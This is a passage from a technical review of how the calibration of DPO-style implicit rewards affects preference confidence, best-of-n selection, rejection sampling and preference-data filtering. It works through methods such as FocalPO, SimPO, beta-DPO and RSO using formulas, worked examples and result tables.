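| Llama 3 Instruct (8B), Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral Base (7B), AlpacaEval 2 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
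| Mistral Base (7B), Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

Liu and colleagues also tested the ordinary focal weight, (1 − p)^γ, which did worse than DPO. They take this as evidence that training should favour correctly ranked pairs. But the test used γ = 1, against 0.05 for FocalPO, so it compared a strong weighting towards misranked pairs with a weak weighting towards correctly ranked ones. The win rates again rise with the ideal confidence for a 70% preference, which is 0.62 for the focal weight, 0.70 for DPO and 0.72 for FocalPO.

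An appendix to the paper suggests that FocalPO curbs overconfidence in wrong rankings. The argument relies on an upper bound on the loss that combines the DPO loss with the entropy of the preference probability. However, an upper bound does not determine where the loss is lowest, and lowering entropy would push confidences away from 0.5. The experiments include no calibration measure that could test this claim.

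### Required margins

Another family of methods sets a target for how far the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the loss −log σ(m − δ), where δ is the target margin. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, with no reference model, so it is not an implicit reward in the sense used so far. The target δ affects the ideal margin in the same way for either kind of reward.

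With a target margin δ, the push becomes σ(δ − m). Relative to plain DPO, this gives badly misranked pairs a weight close to 1 and correctly ranked pairs a weight that rises toward exp(δ), or about 2.7 when δ = 1. A target margin therefore works in the same direction as FocalPO, and Liu and colleagues themselves point out that SimPO's margin reduces the weight on misranked pairs.

For δ = 1, the balance formula gives a 70% preference a margin of 1.43, or a confidence of 0.81. Because the weight ratio is bounded, the margin never exceeds the true log-odds by more than δ, which limits the overconfidence. Meng and colleagues recommend values of δ between 0.5 and 1.5, which give the 70% preference a confidence of 0.75 to 0.86. They observed that answers improved at first as δ grew and then got worse.

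The next table compares these rules at three preference rates, assuming many labels and a flexible model:

| Rule | True rate 55% | True rate 70% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Focal weight held constant, γ = 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| FocalPO as trained, γ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Weight p^γ held constant, γ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
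| Required margin, δ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Every rule keeps the pairs in the right order of confidence, but required margins don't stretch all log-odds by the same factor, which can make the ideal margins inconsistent. Suppose 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 84% then prefer A to C. With δ = 1, the ideal margins are 1.43, 1.43 and 2.53. The first two must add up to the third, but they add up to 2.86. No set of rewards fits all three, so the learned rewards depend on how often each comparison appears, even with unlimited data. A constant focal weight avoids this problem because it divides every log-odds by the same number.

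Some methods vary the target from pair to pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) computes each pair's target by comparing current margins with a queue of recent ones, and keeps the average target at a chosen value. If larger margins lead to larger targets, a label the model agrees with gets a higher target than the opposite label would, which adds to the overconfidence.

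*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) interprets plain DPO as a loss with a target margin set by the reference model. When the reference model gives the losing answer a higher probability than the winning one, the target is negative, and a tuned model can reach a low loss while still being more likely to produce the losing answer. The paper proposes losses whose targets are never negative. These may well improve what the model writes, but preference confidence measures the change from the reference model, so a negative target is not an error in that measure. Raising only the negative targets would give extra weight to labels for whichever answer is less likely under the reference model, and the confidence in that answer would be too high.

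### Adjusting β during training

Varying β between pairs doesn't harm calibration if β doesn't depend on which response won and the evaluator uses the same β for each pair as training did. *SP^2DPO* (2026) sets each pair's β before training, using a language model's analysis of what the comparison is about, so that a serious safety violation can count differently from a matter of style. An evaluator who applied a single β to every pair would underestimate some confidences and overestimate others.

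*β-DPO* (2024) instead adjusts β during training. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO*, the value for a batch of pairs is β[1 + k(h − h₀)], where h is the batch's average margin in favour of the labelled winners, h₀ is a set level and k controls the strength of the adjustment. In a large batch, one pair's label hardly affects h, so the adjusted β is nearly the same whichever answer won, and the ideal confidence barely shifts. However, evaluation is harder because no single β describes the whole run.

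Applying the rule to each pair separately would be different, because the winner's margin changes sign when the label flips. Suppose β rises from its original value by 20% for each unit of that margin above zero, and falls likewise below zero, while the code treats β as a constant in the gradient. The ideal confidence for a 70% preference, computed with the original β, then becomes about 0.77. This is consistent with the observation in *β-DPO* that adjusting β per pair can widen the spread of reward gaps. In tests on four data mixtures, adjusting β per batch improved on a fixed β by 7% to 20%, whereas adjusting it per pair was 2% worse in one mixture and 42% worse in another. *β-DPO* uses "calibration" to mean tuning β, and did not test whether confidences were accurate.

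*β-DPO* also filters each batch, and the filter does depend on the winner. It samples each pair with probability proportional to a bell curve centred on h₀, evaluated at the pair's margin. If h₀ is positive, the filter is more likely to keep a label that the model agrees with than the opposite label. When the selection probabilities follow the curve exactly, the filter divides the log-odds by 1 − 2h₀/s², where s is the curve's standard deviation. With h₀ = 0.5 and s = 2, a 70% preference becomes 76%.

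*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises adjusting β per batch because the result depends strongly on how many pairs the hardware processes at once. Its method chooses β for each pair by checking how the model's preference for the winner responds to small changes in β. To read a confidence from such a model, an evaluator would have to decide which β to use for a pair outside the training data.

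Larger reward margins are not necessarily better calibrated. *AdaDPO* (2026), which rebalances DPO's gradient, reports larger reward margins, higher ranking accuracy and lower evaluation loss than DPO at the same β. Of these, only the lower loss is evidence about calibration, and only if both methods are scored with the same loss. The AdaDPO variant in the experiments normalises for length, so its own loss is not the log loss of DPO's preference confidence.

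### What DPO Unchained proves about proper losses

The main theorem of *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a wide range of altered losses a basis in the theory of proper losses. It states that for any loss that falls strictly as the winner's margin grows, and any strictly increasing curve that turns margins into choice probabilities, some strictly proper loss connects the two. The loss need not be convex, and the curve need not be logistic. The theorem does not cover losses that fall and then rise again, such as the squared loss of IPO. Strictly speaking, it does not cover FocalPO's loss either, though at γ = 0.05 that loss changes direction only at a margin of about −20.

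The theorem is consistent with the proof by Charoenphakdee and colleagues that focal loss is not proper, even though focal loss also falls strictly with the margin. A proper loss for a yes-or-no outcome has two halves, one for each outcome. The proof in *DPO Unchained* takes the given loss as one half and constructs the other to match. DPO-style training instead applies the given loss to whichever answer won. With the logistic curve, this is the same as using the constructed half for log loss, but not for focal loss.

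So a method can satisfy the theorem and still learn the wrong confidence. The paper's own test loss is an example. It equals exp(−m) for pairs that the model ranks well and levels off for pairs it ranks badly, with a constant a that sets where the change occurs. At a = 3, the balance formula gives half the true log-odds for preferences up to 69%, so a 69% preference gets a confidence of 0.60. Above that, the formula gives no finite margin, and the model's confidence in a 70% preference drifts toward certainty.

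Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with this loss and compared its answers with those of a model trained with the plain exponential loss. Its answers won 53.0% of comparisons at a = 3, 54.5% at a = 6 and 44.6% at a = 10, averaged over two runs. They measured only win rates and present this as a toy experiment.

They also bring SimPO's target margin into the theory by allowing people to decline to choose. With a target margin of 1, two equally good answers each have a 0.27 probability of being chosen, and the remaining 0.46 is the probability of no choice. Every pair in SimPO's training data has a winner, so the data include no cases where people declined to choose. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, the margin that minimizes SimPO's loss with the same target gives probabilities of 0.61 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.31 for no choice.

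None of the studies of these DPO variants appears to report ECE or a Brier score for preference confidence. One reason may be that a model can give good answers without calibrated confidence. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) leaves the curve from margins to choice probabilities unknown and proves that, under certain conditions, training can still approach the best model for a given KL budget. The reward only has to be right up to a positive scale factor and a per-prompt constant. Halving every margin therefore doesn't make the answers worse if the developer resets the distance from the reference model, but it turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.75.

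## Does miscalibration mislead best-of-n selection?

Miscalibration often doesn't mislead best-of-n selection. The method compares answers to a single prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only their order matters. A badly overconfident reward model can therefore select the same answers as a calibrated one. Errors are harmful only if they change which answer comes first, and as n grows, such errors increasingly occur among the highest-scoring answers.

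### Why the scale of the rewards drops out

Suppose four answers to a prompt have implicit rewards of 0.2, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5. Best-of-4 keeps the second. If every reward were five times as large, the model's confidence that the second answer beats the fourth would rise from 0.60 to 0.88, but the second answer would still win. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove more generally that the value of best-of-n stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

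Uniform overconfidence therefore doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects. Scoring a trained model with the wrong β doesn't either, because it multiplies all the model's rewards by the same number. The constant β log Z(x) also has no effect, because it is the same for every answer to one prompt. Training with a different β can change the selection, because it produces a different model that may order the answers differently.

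The scale of the reward matters again once a system adds another term to it, such as the length penalty that Chen and colleagues used. If the rewards were five times too large, a penalty tuned for correctly scaled rewards would have only a fifth of its intended influence.

Scale also matters when developers train a model against the reward. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by c has the same effect on KL-regularised training as dividing β by c, so two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different tuned models.

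### When reweighting changes the winner

Some weighting rules, such as a constant focal weight or Dr.DPO with β′ = 2, only scale all the ideal margins by the same factor. With enough labels and a flexible model, they don't change how the answers are ranked.

A weight that favours one type of answer can change which answer best-of-n selects. Suppose a developer triples the weight of every pair that a refusal won. The ideal margin between two refusals stays the same, because either outcome gets the triple weight, but a refusal's ideal reward rises by log 3, or 1.10, relative to an ordinary answer's.

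Take a prompt to which the model writes a good answer 30% of the time (true reward 1), a refusal 10% of the time (true reward 0) and a poor answer 60% of the time (true reward −1). People prefer the good answer to the refusal at a rate of 0.73. After the reweighting, the refusal's reward is 1.10 and the model's confidence in the good answer is 0.475, so any refusal in the sample wins:

| n | Average true reward, correct order | Average true reward, after reweighting | Refusals selected, after reweighting |
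|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 47% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.00 | over 99% |

A few samples still help the reweighted model avoid poor answers. With 64, the samples almost always include a refusal for it to pick. Yet the model correctly ranks 89% of the pairs whose true rewards differ. Its confidence error is about 0.26. Raising every confidence of 0.70 to 0.99 would produce a slightly larger error without changing any selection.

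Weights that don't depend on which answer won can also make a limited model rank the best answers less accurately. When n is large, the choice is usually between several good answers, and people may be nearly evenly split on them. Giving more weight to pairs with large rating gaps reduces the influence of these close comparisons on training.

### True quality as a function of score rank

The refusal example is a simple case of the analysis by Gui and colleagues. Each possible answer to a prompt has a rank u between 0 and 1, so an answer at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the answers the model would write. Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u. With a useful reward model, Q(u) rises with u.

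The winner of best-of-n has a rank below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average quality of the selected answer is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

At n = 4, the winner comes from the top 10% of scores 34% of the time and from the top 1% 4% of the time. At n = 64, these shares are 99.9% and 47%.

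In the refusal example, Q is −1 up to rank 0.6, 1 from there to rank 0.9, and 0 above that. The integral becomes

V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 2 × 0.6ⁿ,

which gives 0.40 at n = 4 and 0.00 at n = 64, as in the table.

A second formula gives the value of one more sample:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current best. The factor uⁿ is the probability that the current best ranks below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new sample ranks above u. Their product is never negative, so if Q never falls, more samples never hurt.

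If Q falls near the top, that fall counts for more relative to rises at lower ranks as n grows, because uⁿ shrinks more slowly at high ranks. In the example, Q rises by 2 at rank 0.6 and falls by 1 at rank 0.9. Going from four samples to five, the rise adds 0.104 and the fall subtracts 0.066. Going from six to seven, the rise adds 0.037 and the fall subtracts 0.053, so the best n is 6.

Gui and colleagues prove that V can't have more turning points than Q. This corrects a stronger theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), whose framework they build on. Under that theorem, V would have at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, but a small change to the example refutes this. If the top 1% of scores belong to good answers instead of refusals, V rises to 0.50 at n = 6, falls to 0.29 at about n = 24, and climbs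 again to 0.92 by n = 256, so a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the benefit.

Testing with small pools of answers can't show how a reward model performs at the extreme top of its ranking. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top 0.1% of ranks, their values at n = 32 differ by at most about 3% of the quality range, but could differ greatly at n = 1,000.

Gui and colleagues call Q a calibration curve, but it compares score ranks with quality and does not use preference confidence. A low ECE therefore does not guarantee that Q keeps rising. ECE averages over all pairs, and few of those pairs include answers from the top 1%.

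### What kind of error makes quality fall?

To find when Q starts to fall, Gui and colleagues model a score as true quality plus a random error. They assume that quality has a maximum and that the error is independent of quality. An extremely high score can come from a good answer or from a large error, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely.

With Gaussian errors, each further unit of error is much less likely than the one before. The highest scores therefore indicate the best answers, and V keeps rising slowly toward the maximum quality.

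Laplace errors have an exponential tail, so each additional unit of error is less likely by the same factor. Beyond some point, a higher score is no further evidence of quality, and V levels off. Suppose half of all answers are correct, correctness adds 1 to the score, and the Laplace scale is also 1. The share of correct answers among those with the highest scores is then σ(1), or 73%.

Heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, are different because a huge error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one. Extreme scores therefore carry almost no information, and V returns to the quality of a random answer as n grows. If half the answers are correct and the errors have three degrees of freedom, the best n is 11. With five degrees of freedom, and so a lighter tail, the best n is between 22 and 24.

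In simulations with up to 512 samples and uniformly distributed quality, the four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced a clear decline in the selected sample's quality as n grew, in all 24 settings tested. Gaussian and Laplace errors never did. A higher correlation between score and quality made the decline later and smaller but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tail, quality peaked at n = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at n = 32 when it was 0.95.

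Even Gaussian errors can do harm if they are larger for bad answers, because an extreme score then probably belongs to a bad answer with a large error. In one such simulation, quality ran from −1.73 to 1.73, and V peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 1.94, to below its value under random selection. Selection also failed in another setting, where ranking accuracy was 0.83. The case of larger errors on bad answers seems the most relevant to reweighting, because training that gives too little weight to some type of answer could leave larger errors on that type.

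### How often do real reward models fail?

Gui and colleagues tested 13 explicit reward models on five tasks from PPE, a public benchmark covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Each prompt had 32 answers from one of four language models, and a program or answer key determined which were correct. For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring with the share among all 32.

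The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all of them on the programming task:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top four minus average | Best n | Loss in correctness by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.54 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
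| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B, any selection at all was clearly harmful.

In four of the six cases, the reward model ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not, so the fault was not confined to the highest-scored programs. Ordinary ranking accuracy would have revealed it. Gui and colleagues confirmed this by using half of the prompts to predict where a lower n would help on the other half. Given one case where it helped and one where it didn't, the top-four measure identified the right one 98% of the time and ranking accuracy 97%. The difference was not statistically clear, and a lower n clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases, so the comparison has little power.

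The average also hides differences between the models that wrote the programs. With Eurus-RM-7B, the top four programs were 0.130 better than average for Llama 3 8B but 0.127 worse for Claude 3 Haiku. So an n that is safe with one language model may be harmful with another. The incorrect programs near the top looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to have valid syntax and documentation.

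A separate experiment suggests that formatting can make best-of-n selection fail. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and four explicit reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, none showed a clear decline in correctness as n increased. When the Tulu 3 reward model received only the answer, presented as a user's message, correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell by 0.06 by n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers restored the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]". The missing question alone therefore can't explain the decline, and the changed format may well have contributed.

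### Selection methods that hedge against reward errors

Several methods are designed to keep the benefit of sampling without relying entirely on the highest score. Some use the scale of the rewards, so miscalibration affects them even when it doesn't change which response best-of-n selects.

Soft best-of-n selects each answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). With two answers and λ = 1, the probability of selecting the first equals the model's preference confidence in it. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows, and at λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random.

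In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff, and gives zero weight to answers below the cutoff. The method sets the cutoff separately for each prompt, and a caution parameter controls how evenly it spreads the weight.

The next table takes three equally likely answers with correct rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and then multiplies all the rewards by five:

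| Method | Chance of selecting the top answer, correct rewards | Chance, rewards five times too large |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | 51% | 92% |
| Inference-time pessimism, caution 1 | 50% | 92% |
| Soft best-of-n on percentiles (0, 0.5 and 1), λ = 1 | 51% | 51% |

Uniform overconfidence removes most of the hedge. A developer could restore the hedge by dividing λ by five or multiplying the caution parameter by five, but would need to know that the rewards were too large. Tuning the caution parameter on answers of known quality makes this correction automatically. No single value of the parameter can correct rewards that are too large on some prompts and too small on others.

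Khalaf and colleagues partly avoid the problem. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, converts scores to percentiles, then uses true-quality labels to find the best setting. They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random and keeps the highest-scoring answer, so it too depends only on the order of the scores. In one test, they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scores misleading only in the top 5%. From about n = 50, a tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The test shows that errors in a small part of the ranking can mislead ordinary best-of-n, but the researchers introduced those errors deliberately, so it isn't evidence of how common they are.

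Huang and colleagues give a two-part bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good alternative. The first part shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second is proportional to the reward model's root-mean-square error multiplied by the square root of n, so it grows with n. They prove that best-of-n does get worse in this way for some combinations of reward and language model, while their pessimistic rule guarantees a level of performance at any large n.

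Their error measure compares raw scores with true quality, so it penalises even rewards whose only fault is their scale. Multiplying correct rewards by five would make the bound worse but leave the selected answers unchanged. A large error by this measure is therefore weak evidence that best-of-n will fail.

In experiments with the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples, the reward model mattered more than the selection rule. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both rules raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Many of the other differences between the rules were not statistically significant.

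In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) shift gradually between exponential weights, as in soft best-of-n, and the more cautious linear weights, depending on how many of a prompt's answers score close to the maximum. They call a distribution with many such answers heavy-tailed, a different sense of the term from the heavy-tailed errors in Gui and colleagues' analysis. In tests with up to 1,024 samples, their method reached higher quality than pessimism and avoided best-of-n's decline at large n, but its estimate of the tail can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

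Best-of-Tails requires rewards between 0 and 1, with a known maximum. An implicit reward has no natural maximum, and its zero point differs from prompt to prompt. Shifting all of a prompt's rewards by a constant doesn't affect best-of-n, but it would change the estimated tail and the weights in Best-of-Tails. The shape of the scores may also be a poor guide to their reliability. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores, which is not the measure Best-of-Tails uses, failed to predict where a lower n would help.

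The simplest hedge is to limit n. In the six combinations with a negative top-four result, a limit chosen on half of the prompts raised correctness on the other half by an average of 0.092 over n = 32. A soft rule based on percentiles did about as well. Both methods require answers of known quality, but neither depends on the scale of the scores.

### Implicit rewards as selectors

Order invariance and the formula for V(n) hold for any score, so they apply to implicit rewards. The failure rates don't carry over, because they come from explicit reward models, whose errors may be distributed differently.

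Ranking accuracy is a reasonable first guide to how well an implicit reward would select among n answers. Gui and colleagues note that RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark, links accuracy on several skills to best-of-n results. Judging by accuracy, the implicit rewards that Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback would probably be worse than explicit rewards at selecting chat answers but better at selecting code answers. The implicit rewards are also sensitive to paraphrase, which is a concern because n samples often include the same content in different words.

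Chen and colleagues improved their model by training it on answers ranked by implicit reward, which is indirect evidence that such a ranking contains useful information. But without the length penalty, the ranking strongly favoured long answers.

Part of that length bias may come from the implicit reward formula. When the tuned model writes an answer, the log-ratio of each new token is zero or positive on average, because that average is a KL divergence. Longer answers therefore tend to collect higher implicit rewards, whatever their quality. If the average is 0.05 per token and β = 0.1, an answer of 400 tokens gains 2.0 and one of 100 tokens gains 0.5. That difference alone gives a confidence of 0.82 in the longer answer. When the reference model writes the answers, the average is zero or negative, and the bias favors short answers. Annotators' preference for long answers could also have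 contributed to the length bias that Chen and colleagues found.

Sampling from the reference model has the advantage of limiting how often very high implicit rewards occur. The ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's averages 1 over these samples, so at most one answer in t can have a ratio of t or more. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 requires a ratio of about 22,000, so at most about one answer in 22,000 can reach it. The upper tail of the rewards is therefore no heavier than a Laplace tail with scale β. Under the assumptions of Gui and colleagues' theorem, this means best-of-n can't fall all the way back to the quality of a random answer.

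That protection depends on errors being independent of quality, so an implicit reward with larger errors on bad answers could still fail. The protection also disappears when the tuned model writes the candidates, because the answers with the highest ratios are the ones whose frequency tuning has increased most.

Developers who reweight a loss should therefore test selection on answers from the model they will use. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction for a reward bias under best-of-n or further training, with at least two starting models, and tracking length, expressed confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They prove that an evaluator can't tell from scores on a fixed test set whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

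## Does miscalibration mislead rejection sampling and data filtering?

Rejection sampling uses the size of the rewards to decide which answers to keep, so rewards that are too large or too small can cause it to keep or reject the wrong ones, even if they rank every answer correctly. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the answers to one prompt, and some filters for training data also use only order.

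### Two rules with one name

The simpler rule keeps every answer whose reward exceeds a fixed cutoff. The rule that statisticians call rejection sampling accepts each answer with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers also use that term for best-of-n.

The exponential rule samples an answer y from a starting model, usually the reference model, and accepts it with probability

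exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/τ),

where r_max is the highest reward for that prompt and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, it accepts an answer one unit below the best 37% of the time. If all rewards are three times too large, it accepts the same answer 5% of the time. The table shows the effect on three answers that the starting model writes equally often:

| Correct reward, relative to the best | Share of kept answers, correct rewards | Share of kept answers, rewards three times too large |
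|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 95% |
| −1 | 24% | 5% |
| −2 | 9% | 0.2% |

Tripling the rewards has the same effect as dividing τ by three. As τ approaches zero, the rule keeps only the answer with the highest reward, and at a very high τ it keeps everything. *Q-Probe* (2024) proves that soft best-of-n approaches the same distribution as the exponential rule as the number of samples grows, so soft best-of-n has the same sensitivity to the scale of the rewards.

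Overconfidence can let more answers pass a fixed cutoff. If three answers should have rewards of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, only the third should pass a cutoff of 1. But if the model's rewards are three times too large, all three pass.

### Filtering by implicit reward returns the tuned model

The exponential rule keeps each answer in proportion to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ). For an implicit reward, exp(r̂/τ) is the probability ratio π/π_ref raised to the power β/τ, so the kept answers follow

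π_ref(y|x) × [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^(β/τ),

rescaled to add up to one. At τ = β the exponent is 1, the reference probabilities cancel, and the result is π(y|x). Exact rejection sampling from the reference model at temperature β therefore gives the tuned model's own distribution.

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and the tuned model writes them 80% and 20% of the time. At τ = β, the rule always accepts the first answer and accepts the second 25% of the time, so the first makes up 80% of the kept answers. Its share rises to 94% at half that temperature and falls to 67% at twice that temperature.

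Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same mixtures in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and proved that changing the KL penalty changes only the exponent. They approximated the mixtures token by token with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and asked it how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at exponent 0 (the reference model), warned against the idea at exponent 1 (the tuned model), and produced a partly garbled warning at exponent 10. A developer could accidentally produce an exponent of 10 by scoring a model trained at β = 0.01 as if β were 0.1, while leaving τ at 0.01.

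The identity holds whether or not the implicit reward is calibrated, so the filter adds no independent information about the tuned model's answers and reproduces its mistakes. If tuning doubled the probability of a flattering but false answer, that answer appears among the kept answers as often as the tuned model would write it. Filtering also takes more computation than sampling from the tuned model directly, because the average number of draws per kept answer equals the largest ratio π/π_ref, which is about 22,000 if the largest log-ratio is 10.

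Filtering the tuned model's own answers adds one to the exponent. At τ = β, the first answer's share rises from 80% to 94%, so the filter strengthens preferences the model already has. The filter can still be informative when a different model wrote the candidates or will train on the kept answers.

### Why one cutoff doesn't work across prompts

Implicit rewards lack the prompt constant needed to compare answers to different prompts. In the earlier example, the examiner gave both answers to one prompt a score of 5, but their implicit rewards were 0. An answer to the other prompt had an implicit reward of 0.69, though the examiner gave it a score of 0. Keeping only answers with an implicit reward above 0.5 would leave just the one the examiner scored 0.

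Better calibration wouldn't help, because the margins within both prompts are already correct. A cutoff partly selects for prompts on which tuning changed the model a lot. If the reference model already answered a prompt well, tuning may have changed little, in which case all the implicit rewards will be close to zero. The cutoff then removes the prompt from the training data, even though every answer to it is good.

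The exponential rule avoids this problem if r_max is the maximum for the same prompt, because the constant cancels in r − r_max. Keeping a fixed percentage of each prompt's answers also avoids it, because this uses only the order of the rewards. So does subtracting the reward of a baseline answer to the same prompt. A cutoff of 0.85 then means that about 70% of people prefer the kept answers to the baseline, but only if the margins are calibrated.

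### RSO relies on a separate reward model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues brought the exponential rule into preference tuning with a method called RSO in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023). RSO filters the starting model's answers to try to get ones that the ideal tuned model would write, then trains on those.

The reward comes from an explicit model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences to compare two answers. An answer's reward is the log-odds that it beats a baseline answer from the starting model. For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter T5 model generates 64 candidate answers, and the exponential rule accepts eight of them at a temperature of 0.5. The explicit model then labels pairs of accepted answers for training with the DPO loss.

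The experiments used Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The table gives win rates against the datasets' own target answers, with the language model PaLM 2-L as the judge:

| Training data and method | TL;DR | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original human-labelled pairs | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| DPO loss on unfiltered answers from the starting model | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| RSO | 71.9 | 41.0 |
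| Imitating the highest-scoring answer | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| Imitating answers above a fixed cutoff | 34.4 | 15.6 |

The fixed cutoff did worst, but this is weak evidence against cutoffs, because the model trained with it was trained only to imitate the kept answers, not to compare them with rejected ones. On the dialogues, most of RSO's advantage over DPO came from using newly labelled answers from the starting model, and the acceptance rule added only 1.4 points. The rule's benefit was larger with human raters, who chose the RSO answer on 31% of dialogues, against 22% for the version without filtering and 15% for DPO.

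RSO uses both the scale and the order of rewards, since acceptance depends on the size of the reward and the labels depend only on which answer scores higher. Choosing the temperature by experiment can correct for rewards that are uniformly too large. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on TL;DR, and 0.5 worked best. Tripling the rewards at that setting would be like using a temperature of 0.17, which falls between the tested values, so the harm from such an error is unknown.

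An implicit reward would make RSO's filter largely redundant. By the identity above, the accepted answers would come from the existing tuned model or a sharper or flatter version of it, which a developer could sample from directly.

### Selecting pairs with small reward gaps

Implicit rewards can also be used to select pairs that already have labels. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) subtract the loser's implicit reward from the labelled winner's and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They compute the rewards using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned with DPO and its reference model, then train other models on the selected pairs.

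They tested the method on one dataset of human preferences (SHP) and three synthetic ones. The explicit reward models had 2 billion parameters and the DPO models had 8 billion:

| Dataset | RewardBench accuracy: selected 10% / random 10% / all | AlpacaEval 2 win rate: selected 10% / random 10% / all |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.706 / 0.688 / 0.701 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
| Skywork | 0.759 / 0.719 / 0.781 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
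| UltraFeedback | 0.733 / 0.702 / 0.739 | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 0.752 / 0.739 / 0.756 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |

The win rates are adjusted for length. The selected pairs beat random ones in all eight comparisons and often came close to the full dataset. On Skywork, however, there was a large loss in reasoning that isn't visible in the averages. Accuracy there was 0.61 with the selected pairs, 0.63 with random pairs and 0.84 with all of them.

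This method uses only the order of the margins, so multiplying them all by five would select the same pairs. Comparing margins across prompts is legitimate. If the method instead used a fixed threshold on the margin, which the paper offers as an alternative, the selection would depend on the margins' scale.

Errors that change the order of the margins still matter, and answer length could cause them. The selected answers were about 7% longer than average. Choosing the longest pairs on Skywork gave an accuracy of 0.730, better than random selection but well below 0.759. Dividing each reward by the answer's length lowered accuracy to 0.742. Length therefore explains at most part of the gain.

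The more serious concern is that the ranking uses signed margins, so pairs where the selecting model disagrees with the label come first. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each of 100 pairs, every pair has one label, and the selecting model is perfectly calibrated. About 70 pairs will have a margin of +0.85 and 30 a margin of −0.85. Keeping the 30 pairs with the lowest margins would leave only labels that went against the majority, and a model trained on them would learn the reverse preference.

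The good results suggest that this reversal was not widespread. Either the selecting model disagreed with few labels, or the labels were usually right when it disagreed. Selecting by the absolute size of the margin would be safer for calibration, because whether a pair was kept would not depend on which answer won.

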